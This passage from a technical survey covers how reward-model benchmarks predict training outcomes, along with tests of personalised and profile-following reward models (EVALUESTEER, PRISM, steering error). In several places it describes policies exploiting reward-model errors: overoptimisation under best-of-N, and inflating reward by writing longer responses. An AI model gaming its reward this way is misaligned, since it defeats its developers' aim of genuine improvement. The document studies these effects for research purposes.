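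Plain accuracy on the human votes predicted the ratings best. The two correlations based on the overall ranking of chatbots barely predicted them. A reward model can learn that one chatbot is generally better than another without being able to compare two responses from the same chatbot, and training depends on the second ability. On the right-and-wrong data, accuracy and the area under the ROC curve were the most useful measurements, and mathematics was the most useful subject. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings.

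Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the ratings. It rose to 0.80 when they weighted each reward model's weakest categories more heavily, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category. But with only nine policies, the 95% confidence interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95, and the team compared many measurements and categories before identifying the best. The result may also not extend to PPO. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, the Llama-based reward models agreed with 63.2% to 63.5% of PPE's human votes, as many as the best of the matched models, but the policies trained with them were worse.

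### An early test with a known standard

Human votes are expensive and noisy, so Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, created an artificial standard. They trained ten reward models from the same language model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each model in turn served as the true standard, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes. For each of the 90 combinations, they compared a policy optimised for the substitute with one optimised for the standard. For example, if optimising for the standard raises the true score by 2.0 and optimising for the substitute raises it by 1.2, the substitute delivers 60% of the possible gain.

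The correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.64 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce very different shares. Testing five responses per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation for PPO only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67.

How informative accuracy was also depended on the choice of test pairs. For PPO, it was most informative on pairs with a very good response and a middling one, while for best-of-N, pairs with a middling and a poor response worked better. Wen and colleagues attribute this to PPO's stronger optimisation. The policy soon produces mostly good responses, so the reward model has to tell those apart.

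The correlations of 0.75 and 0.64 would probably be lower for reward models from different developers. All ten models shared a base, and randomly reversed labels are a much simpler kind of error than real reward models make.

### Separating the responses a policy writes

Accuracy also leaves out how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that a reward model must separate the responses a policy is likely to write, as well as rank them correctly. They measure this by the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt:

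variance = ½ · E[(r(y) − r(y′))²]

Here y and y′ are two responses drawn independently from the policy. If the policy mostly produces responses with nearly equal scores, the variance is close to zero.

The reason lies in how policy gradient methods such as PPO learn. In a simplified policy with one adjustable number, called a logit, for each response, a training step changes the logit of y in proportion to:

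π(y) · (r(y) − r̄)

The policy produces response y with probability π(y), and r̄ is the average score of its responses. A response becomes more likely only if its score is above r̄, and its probability changes little if its score is close to r̄.

Suppose a policy produces a poor, a middling and a good response equally often, and their true values are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. One scorer ranks all three correctly but scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Two others each spread their scores widely but put one pair in the wrong order.

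| Scorer | Poor | Middling | Good | Pairwise accuracy | Initial rise in true value | True value in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, correct order | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 100% | 0.0009 | 0.9 |
| Wide, poor and middling swapped | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 67% | 0.018 | 0.9 |
| Wide, middling and good swapped | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 67% | 0.018 | 0.5 |

The narrow scorer changes the good response's logit by ⅓ × 0.01 = 0.003 per unit of training time. The scorer that swaps the poor and middling responses changes it by ⅓ × 0.4 = 0.13, 40 times as much. With this scorer, true value rises 20 times as fast at first, and the policy still ends up writing only the good response. The swap is harmless because the policy will abandon both of the swapped responses.

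Training starts equally fast when the scorer swaps the middling and good responses, because the policy quickly stops writing the poor response. The average true value rises from 0.50 to about 0.54, then falls back to 0.50 as the policy moves from the good response to the middling one. The two wide scorers have the same accuracy and the same variance, so you could not tell from either measure which one is safe to use.

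Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores. When all three responses are available, the narrow scorer always picks the good one. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, which helps explain why benchmarks predict best-of-N results better than PPO results.

For policy gradient training, they prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance, so dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies this minimum time by 10. If training also penalises divergence from the starting policy, a narrow range of rewards limits the final result as well as the speed. With an optimisation strength β of 10, the narrow scorer would make the good response only e^(10 × 0.02) = 1.22 times as likely as the poor one, however long training lasted.

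Multiplying the narrow scores by 40 would solve the problem in this example, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on one scale before comparing them. Even then, a reward model can have low variance for a particular policy if most of the range in its scores comes from responses that the policy rarely produces. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would remove the difference between narrow and wide scorers in the table, but it also magnifies any random error in scores that are close together. The theorem does not cover this division.

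### The variance experiment

To test the argument, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with several reward models, treating the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true rewards. They trained some of the reward models on pairs of Pythia's own responses and others on pairs written by other language models. They made one more by compressing ArmoRM's scores, which kept the ranking perfect but made the variance low.

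| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed scores raised true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), one of the imperfect reward models did better than the true scores. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative correlation depends on the deliberate inclusion of a perfectly accurate but compressed reward model, so it isn't evidence that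 accuracy usually does harm. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

High variance doesn't help if the reward model ranks responses poorly. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own score the most, but true reward did not rise to match because the model's accuracy was low. The best reward model also differed between policies.

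The reward model in the third row of the table may explain part of the mismatch that Malik and colleagues found. Of the trained reward models, it was the best at judging other models' responses but the worst at judging the policy's own. A public benchmark contains other models' responses, so it would rank this reward model first among the trained ones. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing accuracy on the policy's own responses. However, their reward models differed only in the share of reversed labels, and reversed labels probably reduce accuracy on all responses alike.

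### Errors that speed up training

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, examines which mistakes matter. It shows that a reward model can help a policy by scoring a mediocre response too low.

Suppose a policy writes an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. The mediocre response's logit rises by 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37 and the excellent one's by 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014, so the mediocre response gains 26 times as fast because it is common. The policy comes to write it almost every time, and then has hardly any excellent responses to learn from. If the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre response −1, only the excellent response scores above average, and the policy moves straight towards it. Shang and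 colleagues prove that the time this mistake saves grows without limit as the excellent response's starting probability falls.

The same effect can make partial credit harmful. In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B was trained to satisfy two formatting rules at once. When one rule was much easier at the start, giving half a point for each rule could leave the policy following only the easy one. Rewarding only full compliance taught both. This did not happen with every pair of rules. A rubric that averages several criteria also gives partial credit, so it carries a similar risk.

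Shang and colleagues used the theory to adjust accuracy. Their measure ignores a ranking error if every rejected response scores below the policy's average, since the policy will move away from those responses anyway. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared the adjusted measure with the gains from training. It usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them was still below 0.4 and in some settings negative.

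### Overoptimisation

Even a reward model that trains a policy well at first can lead to overoptimisation later. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published a formula for this in best-of-N sampling:

gain in true reward = d(a − bd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the selected responses and those of the starting policy. The constant a describes how quickly true reward rises at first, and b describes how quickly errors in the reward model reduce the gain. For best-of-N sampling, the divergence depends only on the number of samples, N, and Wen and colleagues give it as ln N − (N − 1)/N.

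The gain is largest when d = a/(2b). If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain is largest at d = 2, which is a divergence of 4. Solving ln N − (N − 1)/N = 4 gives about 147 samples.

| Samples (N) | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

The reward model's score keeps rising down the table, so a developer who watched only that score would see no reason to stop. With these constants, most of the benefit comes from the first 16 samples and the decline is slow. The gain would not disappear until d = 4, at about 24 million samples. Reinforcement learning can do more damage because its divergence is not tied to the number of samples in this way and can keep growing as training continues.

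Random error alone does not make true reward fall. Wen and colleagues consider a reward model whose score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, the reward model is 75% accurate and, on average, half of any gain in its score is a gain in true reward, so true reward rises more slowly than the score but never falls. In their best-of-N experiments, some combinations of standard and substitute behaved like this, while others with similar accuracy showed a clear fall. A fall requires errors that become more common among high-scoring responses, and ordinary preference pairs may include few such errors.

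Real reward models can fail when choosing among only a few dozen samples. Frick and colleagues increased the number of coding solutions that reward models could choose from, going from 1 to 32, and many of the models eventually began to select worse solutions.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models write out their reasons, which can also be checked for errors that a policy could exploit. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which scored 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2 and were within a point of each other on two other benchmarks. Lai and colleagues then used each to train Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but performance on independent tests improved with Qwen3-14B as the reward model and collapsed with RRM-32B.

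The judges' explanations differed more than their verdicts. In one example, a user describes freezing during a presentation, and the judge correctly prefers the sympathetic response but gives its bulleted list as the reason. A policy trained on such judgements could learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare each explanation with a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, the explanations did not match the reference for 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's.

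Across the generative reward models used to train policies, ordinary accuracy correlated with the policies' average results at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. When a verdict counted as correct only if its reason was also right, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.96. These figures come from a handful of reward models, and the one policy that collapsed may account for much of the difference. A model's written reason is also not necessarily what determined its verdict.

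Rewarding a judge for sound reasons as well as correct verdicts improved the policy trained with it. Lai and colleagues trained two 14-billion-parameter judges on the same data. They rewarded one for every correct verdict and the other only when its reason was also right. The policy's average score on eight tests was 53.9 before training, 59.4 after training with the first judge, and 61.7 after training with the second.

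*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also reports that a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better policy. Policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to increase their reward by writing longer responses, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model. Tracking response length during training is an easy way to detect this failure, which a benchmark score does not predict.

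### Whether rankings carry over to law

General benchmarks may also mislead developers in specialised fields. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of responses to legal tasks, mainly from Chinese law. Annotators wrote a rubric for each task, a program or language model scored the responses against it, and a person checked every pair. Six of the reward models tested on it are also among the leading models on RewardBench 2. Random guessing would score 50% on LegalRewardBench and 25% on RewardBench 2, so only the rankings are comparable.

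| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | LegalRewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 81.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.7% | 78.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 72.8% | 68.9% |

The leader on the general benchmark drops to fifth of the six on legal tasks. Among the other five, only two trade places, and they are less than a point apart on both benchmarks. The leader's drop may be due as much to the language of the tasks as to their legal content. In the same Skywork series, a model built on Qwen, which comes from a Chinese company, scores 7 points higher on the legal tasks than the one built on Llama. An English-language legal benchmark would help separate the two explanations.

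Specialised training did not reliably improve accuracy. LegalOne-8B, a language model developed for law, scored 74.7%, while the general-purpose Qwen3-8B scored 75.7% with a prompt alone. Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on 39,000 pairs of legal responses. Its accuracy fell to 73.0% as a scalar reward model but rose to 79.0% as a generative one. Without this training, Qwen3-8B scored 82.3% when given a reference answer.

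Scores on LegalRewardBench predicted how well reward models selected responses on other legal tasks. Ten reward models each picked the best of four Qwen3-4B responses to each of 100 questions from two other legal tests, and their ranking by results almost matched their ranking on the benchmark, with a correlation of 0.98. The differences were small, though, with average results between 50.9 and 54.3, compared with 51.0 without selection. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that a specialised benchmark for personalised rewards predicts results better than general ones do, both for best-of-N selection and for PPO. Huang and colleagues did not train a policy with any of their reward models, so the legal result covers only selection among finished responses.

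## Testing whether a reward model follows a given profile

General benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 leave out most preferences that differ between users. Records of real choices capture those preferences but make poor diagnostic tests. When a PRISM participant picks a response, nobody can tell whether they chose it for its opinion, length or tone, so a wrong prediction doesn't show what the reward model missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a user profile and writing the responses themselves, so that the profile determines which response is right, much as the context does in the preference-reversal data of Pitis and colleagues.

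### How EVALUESTEER fixes the right answer

Ghate and colleagues took the values of their simulated users from the World Values Survey, which covers more than 100 countries. Ten of its questions place a person on two axes. The first runs from traditional to secular values on matters such as God, authority and national pride. The second runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which put quality of life and participation first.

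The researchers sorted about 94,000 respondents by their answers, identified 18 combinations of values, and chose one real respondent to represent each. They rewrote each chosen respondent's survey answers as a list of up to about 200 statements. They then combined each of these value profiles with 16 style profiles, which gave 288 users. The style profiles cover every combination of long or short, hard or easy to read, confident or tentative, and warm or cold.

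Next, they matched 24 survey questions with 24 prompts that PRISM participants had written. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote two responses that implied opposite stances without quoting the survey, then rewrote both in each of the contrasting styles. Verbose versions averaged 218 words and concise ones 49. The reward model judges six pairs for each combination of 288 users, 24 prompts and 4 style contrasts, for a total of 165,888 pairs.

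The table shows the six kinds of pair and the right answer for each when values take priority. The last two columns give the accuracy of two imaginary reward models. One follows the user's style perfectly and ignores values, and the other does the reverse. Each picks at random when the two responses don't differ on the feature it follows.

| Stances | Styles | Right answer | Follows style only | Follows values only |
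|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fits the user | Both preferred | Fitting stance | 50% | 100% |
| One fits the user | Both disliked | Fitting stance | 50% | 100% |
| One fits the user | Fitting stance has the preferred style | Fitting stance | 100% | 100% |
| One fits the user | Fitting stance has the disliked style | Fitting stance | 0% | 100% |
| Both fit | One preferred | Preferred style | 100% | 50% |
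| Neither fits | One preferred | Preferred style | 100% | 50% |
| **Average** | | | **67%** | **83%** |

A reward model could therefore reach 67% without using the user's values at all.

### One item from the benchmark

In one item, the prompt is "Should I believe in God?" and the profile lists more than 100 of the user's beliefs. The user has confidence in the World Bank, thinks robberies are frequent in the neighbourhood, and trusts people of another religion but wouldn't want them as neighbours. The statement "God is not important in my life" appears far down the list. Four more lines state the user's preference for responses that are long, sophisticated, tentative and warm.

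Response A calls belief a personal decision and says that some people find meaning in faith and others in relationships, hobbies or secular philosophies. Response B presents faith as a source of purpose, comfort and moral guidance, and mentions only briefly that the choice is personal. Both are long, so they can't be told apart by length. A is the right answer because of the user's one statement about God. Neither response argues against belief, but the benchmark only requires the right response to be clearly closer to the user's stance than the other.

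Statements in a profile can conflict. Another user who got the same prompt also said that God was unimportant, but agreed that the only acceptable religion was their own and wanted children to learn religious faith. GPT-4.1-Mini chose the response in favour of faith when it answered directly, and the other response when it reasoned first. The benchmark counts choosing the response in favour of faith as an error, although a careful person who read the whole profile might have chosen it too.

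### Finding the relevant facts

Ghate and colleagues tested four general language models as judges and two scalar reward models. The best accuracy with a full profile was 73.5%, from GPT-4.1-Mini when it reasoned first and was instructed to put values before style. When the researchers supplied only the relevant value and style preferences, accuracy was above 99%. The responses are the same in both cases, so the judge can evidently recognise which one fits a stated belief but has difficulty working out which of the user's many beliefs matters for the question.

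The table shows results for four of the six models, with the full profile used in every column. The figures for GPT-4.1-Mini and Gemini exclude pairs that differ in warmth, where accuracy was about three points lower.

| Reward model | No stated priority | Values first | Values first, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 66% | 67% | 74% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 71% | 71% | 70% |
| Skywork-Qwen-3-8B (scalar) | 63% | 62% | not applicable |
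| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 57% | 56% | not applicable |

Both scalar models scored below the 67% that a perfect style follower would get. Skywork-Qwen's accuracy rose from 45% with no profile to about 53% with a profile containing only values, which suggests it made some use of the values, but a perfect values follower would get 83%.

When the profile included values, reasoning raised GPT-4.1-Mini's accuracy by five to six points and Qwen-2.5-7B's by two to four, but it didn't help when the profile covered only style. This fits the idea that the hard part is finding the relevant belief, since a preference for short answers applies to every question and needs no search. Gemini and Llama-3.1-8B gained nothing from reasoning. For Gemini, this may be because Ghate and colleagues had turned off its built-in reasoning and limited its output length.

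The gap between 74% and 99% partly follows from how the researchers selected the items. They kept a conversation only if GPT-4.1 answered it perfectly when given just the relevant facts. GPT-4.1 would therefore score 100% in that condition, and the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini would probably come close. This filter usefully removes items whose responses don't clearly express the intended stance, but the 99% ceiling doesn't show how well reward models judge ordinary responses, even when given the relevant facts. A small scalar model may also fall short partly because it fails to recognise the stance in a response, not only because it fails to find the relevant belief.

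Some of the gap may also be legitimate disagreement, as with the user who was indifferent to God but strict about religion. The label depends on the answer to one survey question, and the 24 prompts limit how many questions the test covers. Three annotators judged 200 of the synthetic responses and found 98.6% acceptable on average, but they rated the texts and did not predict what a user with the full profile would choose. Ghate and colleagues regard the controlled setting as an upper bound on how well reward models would follow real profiles.

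### Leanings without a profile

The researchers also ran the test with no information about the user, to see which responses the models favour by default. All six models favoured responses that gave less importance to God, national pride and respect for authority, and that valued quality of life over security. The models differed most on abortion, homosexuality and whether strangers can be trusted. They were strongly secular and moderately in favour of self-expression on the survey's two axes.

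These defaults were not neutral with respect to the simulated users. Without a profile, the best model's accuracy was 42%. Half of the users prefer each style, so any default style would be right in 50% of the two kinds of pair that style decides. This implies that the model's default stance matched the user's in only about 38% of the other pairs. A profile has to overcome that default before it can improve on chance. With a profile, though, the models were only one or two points more accurate for secular users than for traditional ones.

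The secular leaning may partly reflect a preference for balanced answers. In the item about God, the response that suits a secular user describes both believers and non-believers, while the other focuses on the benefits of faith. A reward model trained to favour even-handed answers would score the first higher even if it had no preference for secular views. GPT-4o wrote every response and may have argued some positions better than others, which could also contribute to the leaning.

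The models generally preferred responses that were long, cold and hard to read, though Gemini clearly preferred short ones. The base model probably contributes to such differences. In earlier work, Christian and colleagues found that the choice between Llama and Gemma as the base accounted for more than a quarter of the variation in how differently reward models ranked one-word answers.

### When style and values conflict

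Suppose a user wants short answers and is not religious, and the reward model must choose between a long secular response and a short religious one. When the instructions did not specify whether style or values mattered more, the six models chose the response with the preferred style about 66% of the time and the one with the preferred values about 34%. The gap was widest for Skywork-Qwen, at roughly 73% to 27%.

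A full profile has up to about 200 statements about values and only four about style, so the style preferences might be easier to find. Ghate and colleagues therefore repeated the test with four statements of each kind, at least one of them relevant to the prompt, and the models still favoured style.

But the differences in style were easier to see than the differences in values. GPT-4o had instructions to make the styles contrast as much as possible, whereas the less suitable stance was sometimes merely neutral. The annotators agreed on whether a response had the intended style in 98.8% of cases, but on whether it expressed the intended value in only 84.4%. To show that reward models give more weight to style as such, a test would need style and value differences that people find equally noticeable. Choosing style isn't clearly a mistake either, because the profile doesn't specify whether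 the user would give up the style or the value. Some people would choose an answer they disagree with over one they endorse if the first were much easier to read.

Choosing against values is a mistake when the instructions put values first, and the evidence against the models is stronger in this case. Conflicts make up one sixth of all pairs, so a model that chose values in 34% of them would gain 11 points in overall accuracy if it then followed the instruction every time. GPT-4.1-Mini gained about one point without reasoning and three with it, and both scalar models lost about one point. Scalar models usually learn from pairs of finished answers, so their training rarely involves following instructions about how to judge.

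### Newer models

The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and no EVALUESTEER results for newer ones seem to have been published. Current reasoning models would probably do better, given how much even a short chain of reasoning helped GPT-4.1-Mini. The 74% figure is best treated as a measure of small and medium-sized models in 2025.

The closest newer evidence is RMGAP, from May 2026. Zhou and Li tested models with up to 685 billion parameters, but the best, at 70.0% accuracy, had only 8 billion. RMGAP's prompts express the preference themselves, without a long list of irrelevant beliefs, so failure to find the right fact can't explain the errors. Instead, the models had trouble deciding which of several styles suited a request, and the scalar models did worst on requests for mathematics or code. The leading model was 65.9% accurate on those tasks and 73.2% on questions about safety.

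RMGAP also shows that a model's score can depend heavily on the scoring method. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 66.8% accurate with one method but only 43.8% accurate when it rated each response separately. The second figure is below chance, probably because separate ratings often tie and a tie counts as an error. Qwen2.5-7B is also one of the judges in EVALUESTEER, so a low score there may reflect the prompt format as much as the model.

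### Whose opinions reward models favour

Real users seldom provide 200 statements about their values, but an operator may know their age, sex or region. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested, mostly with data gathered in 2024, which groups' opinions seven open reward models favour and whether naming a group changes this.

The main test used 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, with answers from 60 demographic groups in the United States. The reward model scores every answer option, and a softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Elle then compares these shares with the group's answers. For options with a natural order, the alignment on one question is:

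alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of options, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn the model's distribution of answers into the group's. Movement is the share of answers moved times the number of steps it moves along the options. Suppose the options are "agree", "unsure" and "disagree", and the model's shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 while the group's are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Then 0.3 has to move two steps, from "agree" to "disagree", so W is 0.6 and the alignment is 1 − 0.6/2 = 0.7.

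On average, the models agreed most with people from the American South and people with less formal education. They agreed less with some religious groups and with people at the political extremes. Different models ranked the groups similarly, with an average correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 for income but only 0.05 for US citizenship.

The overall level of alignment differed much more between models than between groups. In a similar test on PRISM, agreement with all participants combined ranged from 0.732 for one model to 0.930 for another. Part of this range may be an artefact, because the scale of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. Scores of 2 and 1 give shares of 0.73 and 0.27, while scores of 10 and 5 give 0.993 and 0.007, although the ranking is the same. A model whose scores are close together therefore gives nearly even shares, which match any group whose answers are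 evenly divided. This could also help explain the poor match with people at the political extremes, if their answers are more concentrated on a few options.

Elle put one of three texts before each question to steer the models toward a particular group. One was a short biography, such as "I was born as a female". Another was an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and the third was a survey question about the group with its answer filled in. All three had statistically significant effects, but the effect sizes were only 0.064 to 0.148, and 0.1 is conventionally considered small. Most models matched the groups better without any of these texts. In a separate test of stereotypes, steering made two of five models more likely to favour stereotyped text and one less likely.

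Men and women give similar answers to many survey questions, so even a perfect reward model's scores should often change only slightly when it is told the user's sex. Those changes should still improve the match, but they usually didn't. EVALUESTEER's profiles worked better, in part because they state the relevant belief, whereas a reward model given only a demographic label has to infer it. The seven models are also older and mostly weaker than those in EVALUESTEER, so how well a current model would use such labels remains uncertain.

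### Too little, too much and in the wrong direction

Steering error has two parts, miscalibration and side effects, and a right-or-wrong score like EVALUESTEER's can miss both. Chang and colleagues measured these errors in language models that rewrite text.

Let z₀ be the original text, z* the target and ẑ the model's output, each as a point in the space of text properties. A line from z₀ through z* gives the direction the user asked for:

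miscalibration = (error along the line) / (distance from z₀ to z*)

side effect = (distance of ẑ from the line) / (distance from z₀ to ẑ)

Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.5, and a user wants to raise the difficulty to 0.7 and keep the formality at 0.5.

| Output (difficulty, formality) | What went wrong | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
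| (0.7, 0.5) | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.5) | Too little change | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| (1.0, 0.5) | Too much change | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.8) | Became more formal | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |

All four outputs are harder to read than the original, so they would all pass a test that checked only for harder text. The last three have the same steering error but need different corrections.

The last row resembles what real models do. When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama-3.3-70B tended to make it more formal as well. Its median steering error was 0.404 when the user wanted both properties to move in the same direction and 0.535 when the user wanted opposite directions, such as harder to read but less formal. Difficult texts are often formal, and the model seems to have learned to change the two together.

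More detailed prompts reduced miscalibration but left large side effects. Sampling several rewrites and keeping the one with the smallest steering error worked better. With four samples, the small Llama-3.1-8B had a median error of 0.404, lower than the 0.429 GPT-4.1 had with one sample. Each further doubling of the number of samples reduced the error by at most 0.031.

Chang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning on difficulty and formality alone. They compared three rewards, each penalising a different error. The table gives average errors on new texts.

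| Model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 samples | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce the whole steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Penalising only miscalibration or only side effects made the other worse. Penalising the whole steering error greatly reduced miscalibration, but side effects were slightly larger than before training. The original model's low figure for side effects is misleading because it copied the text unchanged in 13.2% of cases, which produces no side effects. The trained model never did this.

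### Measuring the same errors in a reward model

A reward model outputs a score, so a test of whether it follows a profile should track how the profile changes the differences between scores. If a user's profile specifies short answers, for example, the test can compare the scores of a short and a long response that are otherwise alike, and those of a correct and an incorrect response of the same length.

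| Score difference | Without the profile | Intended with it | Actual with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short minus long | −1.0 | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| Correct minus incorrect | +2.0 | +2.0 | +0.5 |

With the profile, the model ranks both pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. But the first pair's score difference changed by 1.2 when it should have changed by 2.4, a miscalibration of 0.5. The second pair's difference should have stayed the same but fell by 1.5. Chang and colleagues' formula gives a side effect of 1.5 / √(1.2² + 1.5²) = 0.78. Training a policy on these scores would reward accuracy much less for this user than for others, although the user asked only for brevity.

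Such a test would need responses that differ in one property at a time. EVALUESTEER's texts come close, because GPT-4o rewrote each one separately for length, difficulty, confidence and warmth. Anyone with the texts could check whether a profile that mentions only length leaves the scores for warmth unchanged, as it should. But the texts have only two levels of each style, too few to show whether a reward model favours a moderate length when the user wants one. RMGAP's responses have five levels on each of five dimensions, but several dimensions change at once.

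The intended amount of change is harder to establish. Chang and colleagues could calculate reading difficulty with a formula and set the target themselves, but no formula gives the right score difference for a user who likes short answers. Researchers could estimate it from people's choices. If users with this profile choose the short response 80% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies a score difference of ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.4, the figure in the table. This method requires many choices for each profile and works only if the reward model's score differences correspond to probabilities. If the model's scale is arbitrary, researchers would first have to rescale the scores using choices that the profile doesn't affect.

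Existing tests only partly check whether a reward model follows a given profile. The label-swap test checks whether a verdict reverses when it should. The measure of calibrated steerability that Hong and colleagues used concerns the amount of change, but it counts how many verdicts follow a reversed preference, not how far scores move. Neither measures changes in qualities the user never mentioned.

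Evaluators must also decide which changes count as side effects. A user who wants short answers has probably accepted some loss of detail, so a lower reward for completeness may be right, but a lower reward for accuracy is not. *VALUEFLOW* (2026), a study of text generation, reports that steering towards a value changed answers to prompts that had little to do with that value about as much as answers to closely related prompts. Changing the answers to loosely related prompts is faithful steering if the user wants their values to shape those answers, and a side effect if not.

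## Testing how well rewards fit individual users

Invented profiles make the right answer clear, but testing on them can't show whether a reward model suits real people. Researchers therefore also test reward models on the choices, questions and writing of particular individuals. These tests range from ranking pairs of responses to comparing a policy's output with something the user wrote. So far, good results on ranking have been a poor predictor of good results on comparisons with the user's writing.

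### What PRISM records

Many results for personalised reward models rely on PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants first completed a survey about their background, described their values in a few sentences, wrote instructions for how a chatbot should behave and rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity. Each then held about six conversations: two on any subject, two about something important to them and two about something controversial in their community.

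Up to four of 21 chatbots answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The highest-rated chatbot then continued the conversation, giving two answers to rate at each turn. Unlike a simple choice between answers, these ratings show how much better one answer seemed than another, but two people may use the slider differently.

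Tastes varied a good deal. In the US sample, participants shown the most popular chatbot and three random others would choose the most popular one only 45% of the time. But what people called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring an answer, so a profile based on stated preferences may predict a person's choices poorly.

PRISM also has limits as a test. Participants chose their own topics, so two people rarely judged the same answers, and their ratings may differ because of the topic rather than their tastes. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this freedom reduces statistical power. They also told the chatbots to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so PRISM provides little evidence about who likes long answers.

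### Too few choices per person

Ryan and colleagues built a benchmark called PersonalRewardBench from PRISM and Chatbot Arena. They kept people with at least five preference pairs and dropped questions that a language model classified as unsuitable for personalisation, along with pairs on which automated judges agreed. Only 131 of the 13,383 people in their Chatbot Arena data remained, with a median of 7 pairs each. The 723 remaining PRISM participants had a median of 22 pairs, but they revealed less than 22 separate comparisons would, because someone who rates four answers to one message produces six pairs from a single ranking.

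Ten test pairs are too few to show how well a reward model fits one person. If the model predicts that person's choices correctly 65% of the time, its measured accuracy on ten independent pairs would typically be off by about 15 points by chance. Measuring the accuracy to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, would take about 350 pairs.

Averaging over many people helps, but the average doesn't show which of them the model serves badly. Even the average is uncertain for Chatbot Arena, where the margin of error for a trained reward model is about five points.

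In the clearest result on PersonalRewardBench, a fixed reward model with no information about the user was more accurate than three personalised methods. Two of these, VPL and PAL, describe each user by a few numbers, and the third, group preference optimisation (GPO), predicts a group's preferences from its earlier ones. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the fixed model was 68.3% accurate on Chatbot Arena and 64.3% on PRISM, while the best personalised results were 56.7% and 58.2%. The comparison was uneven, because the fixed model could also learn from the many people who had supplied too few choices for personalisation. The fixed model is still a fair standard to beat, because a company could also train on those people's choices.

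### Pairs built from users' own requirements

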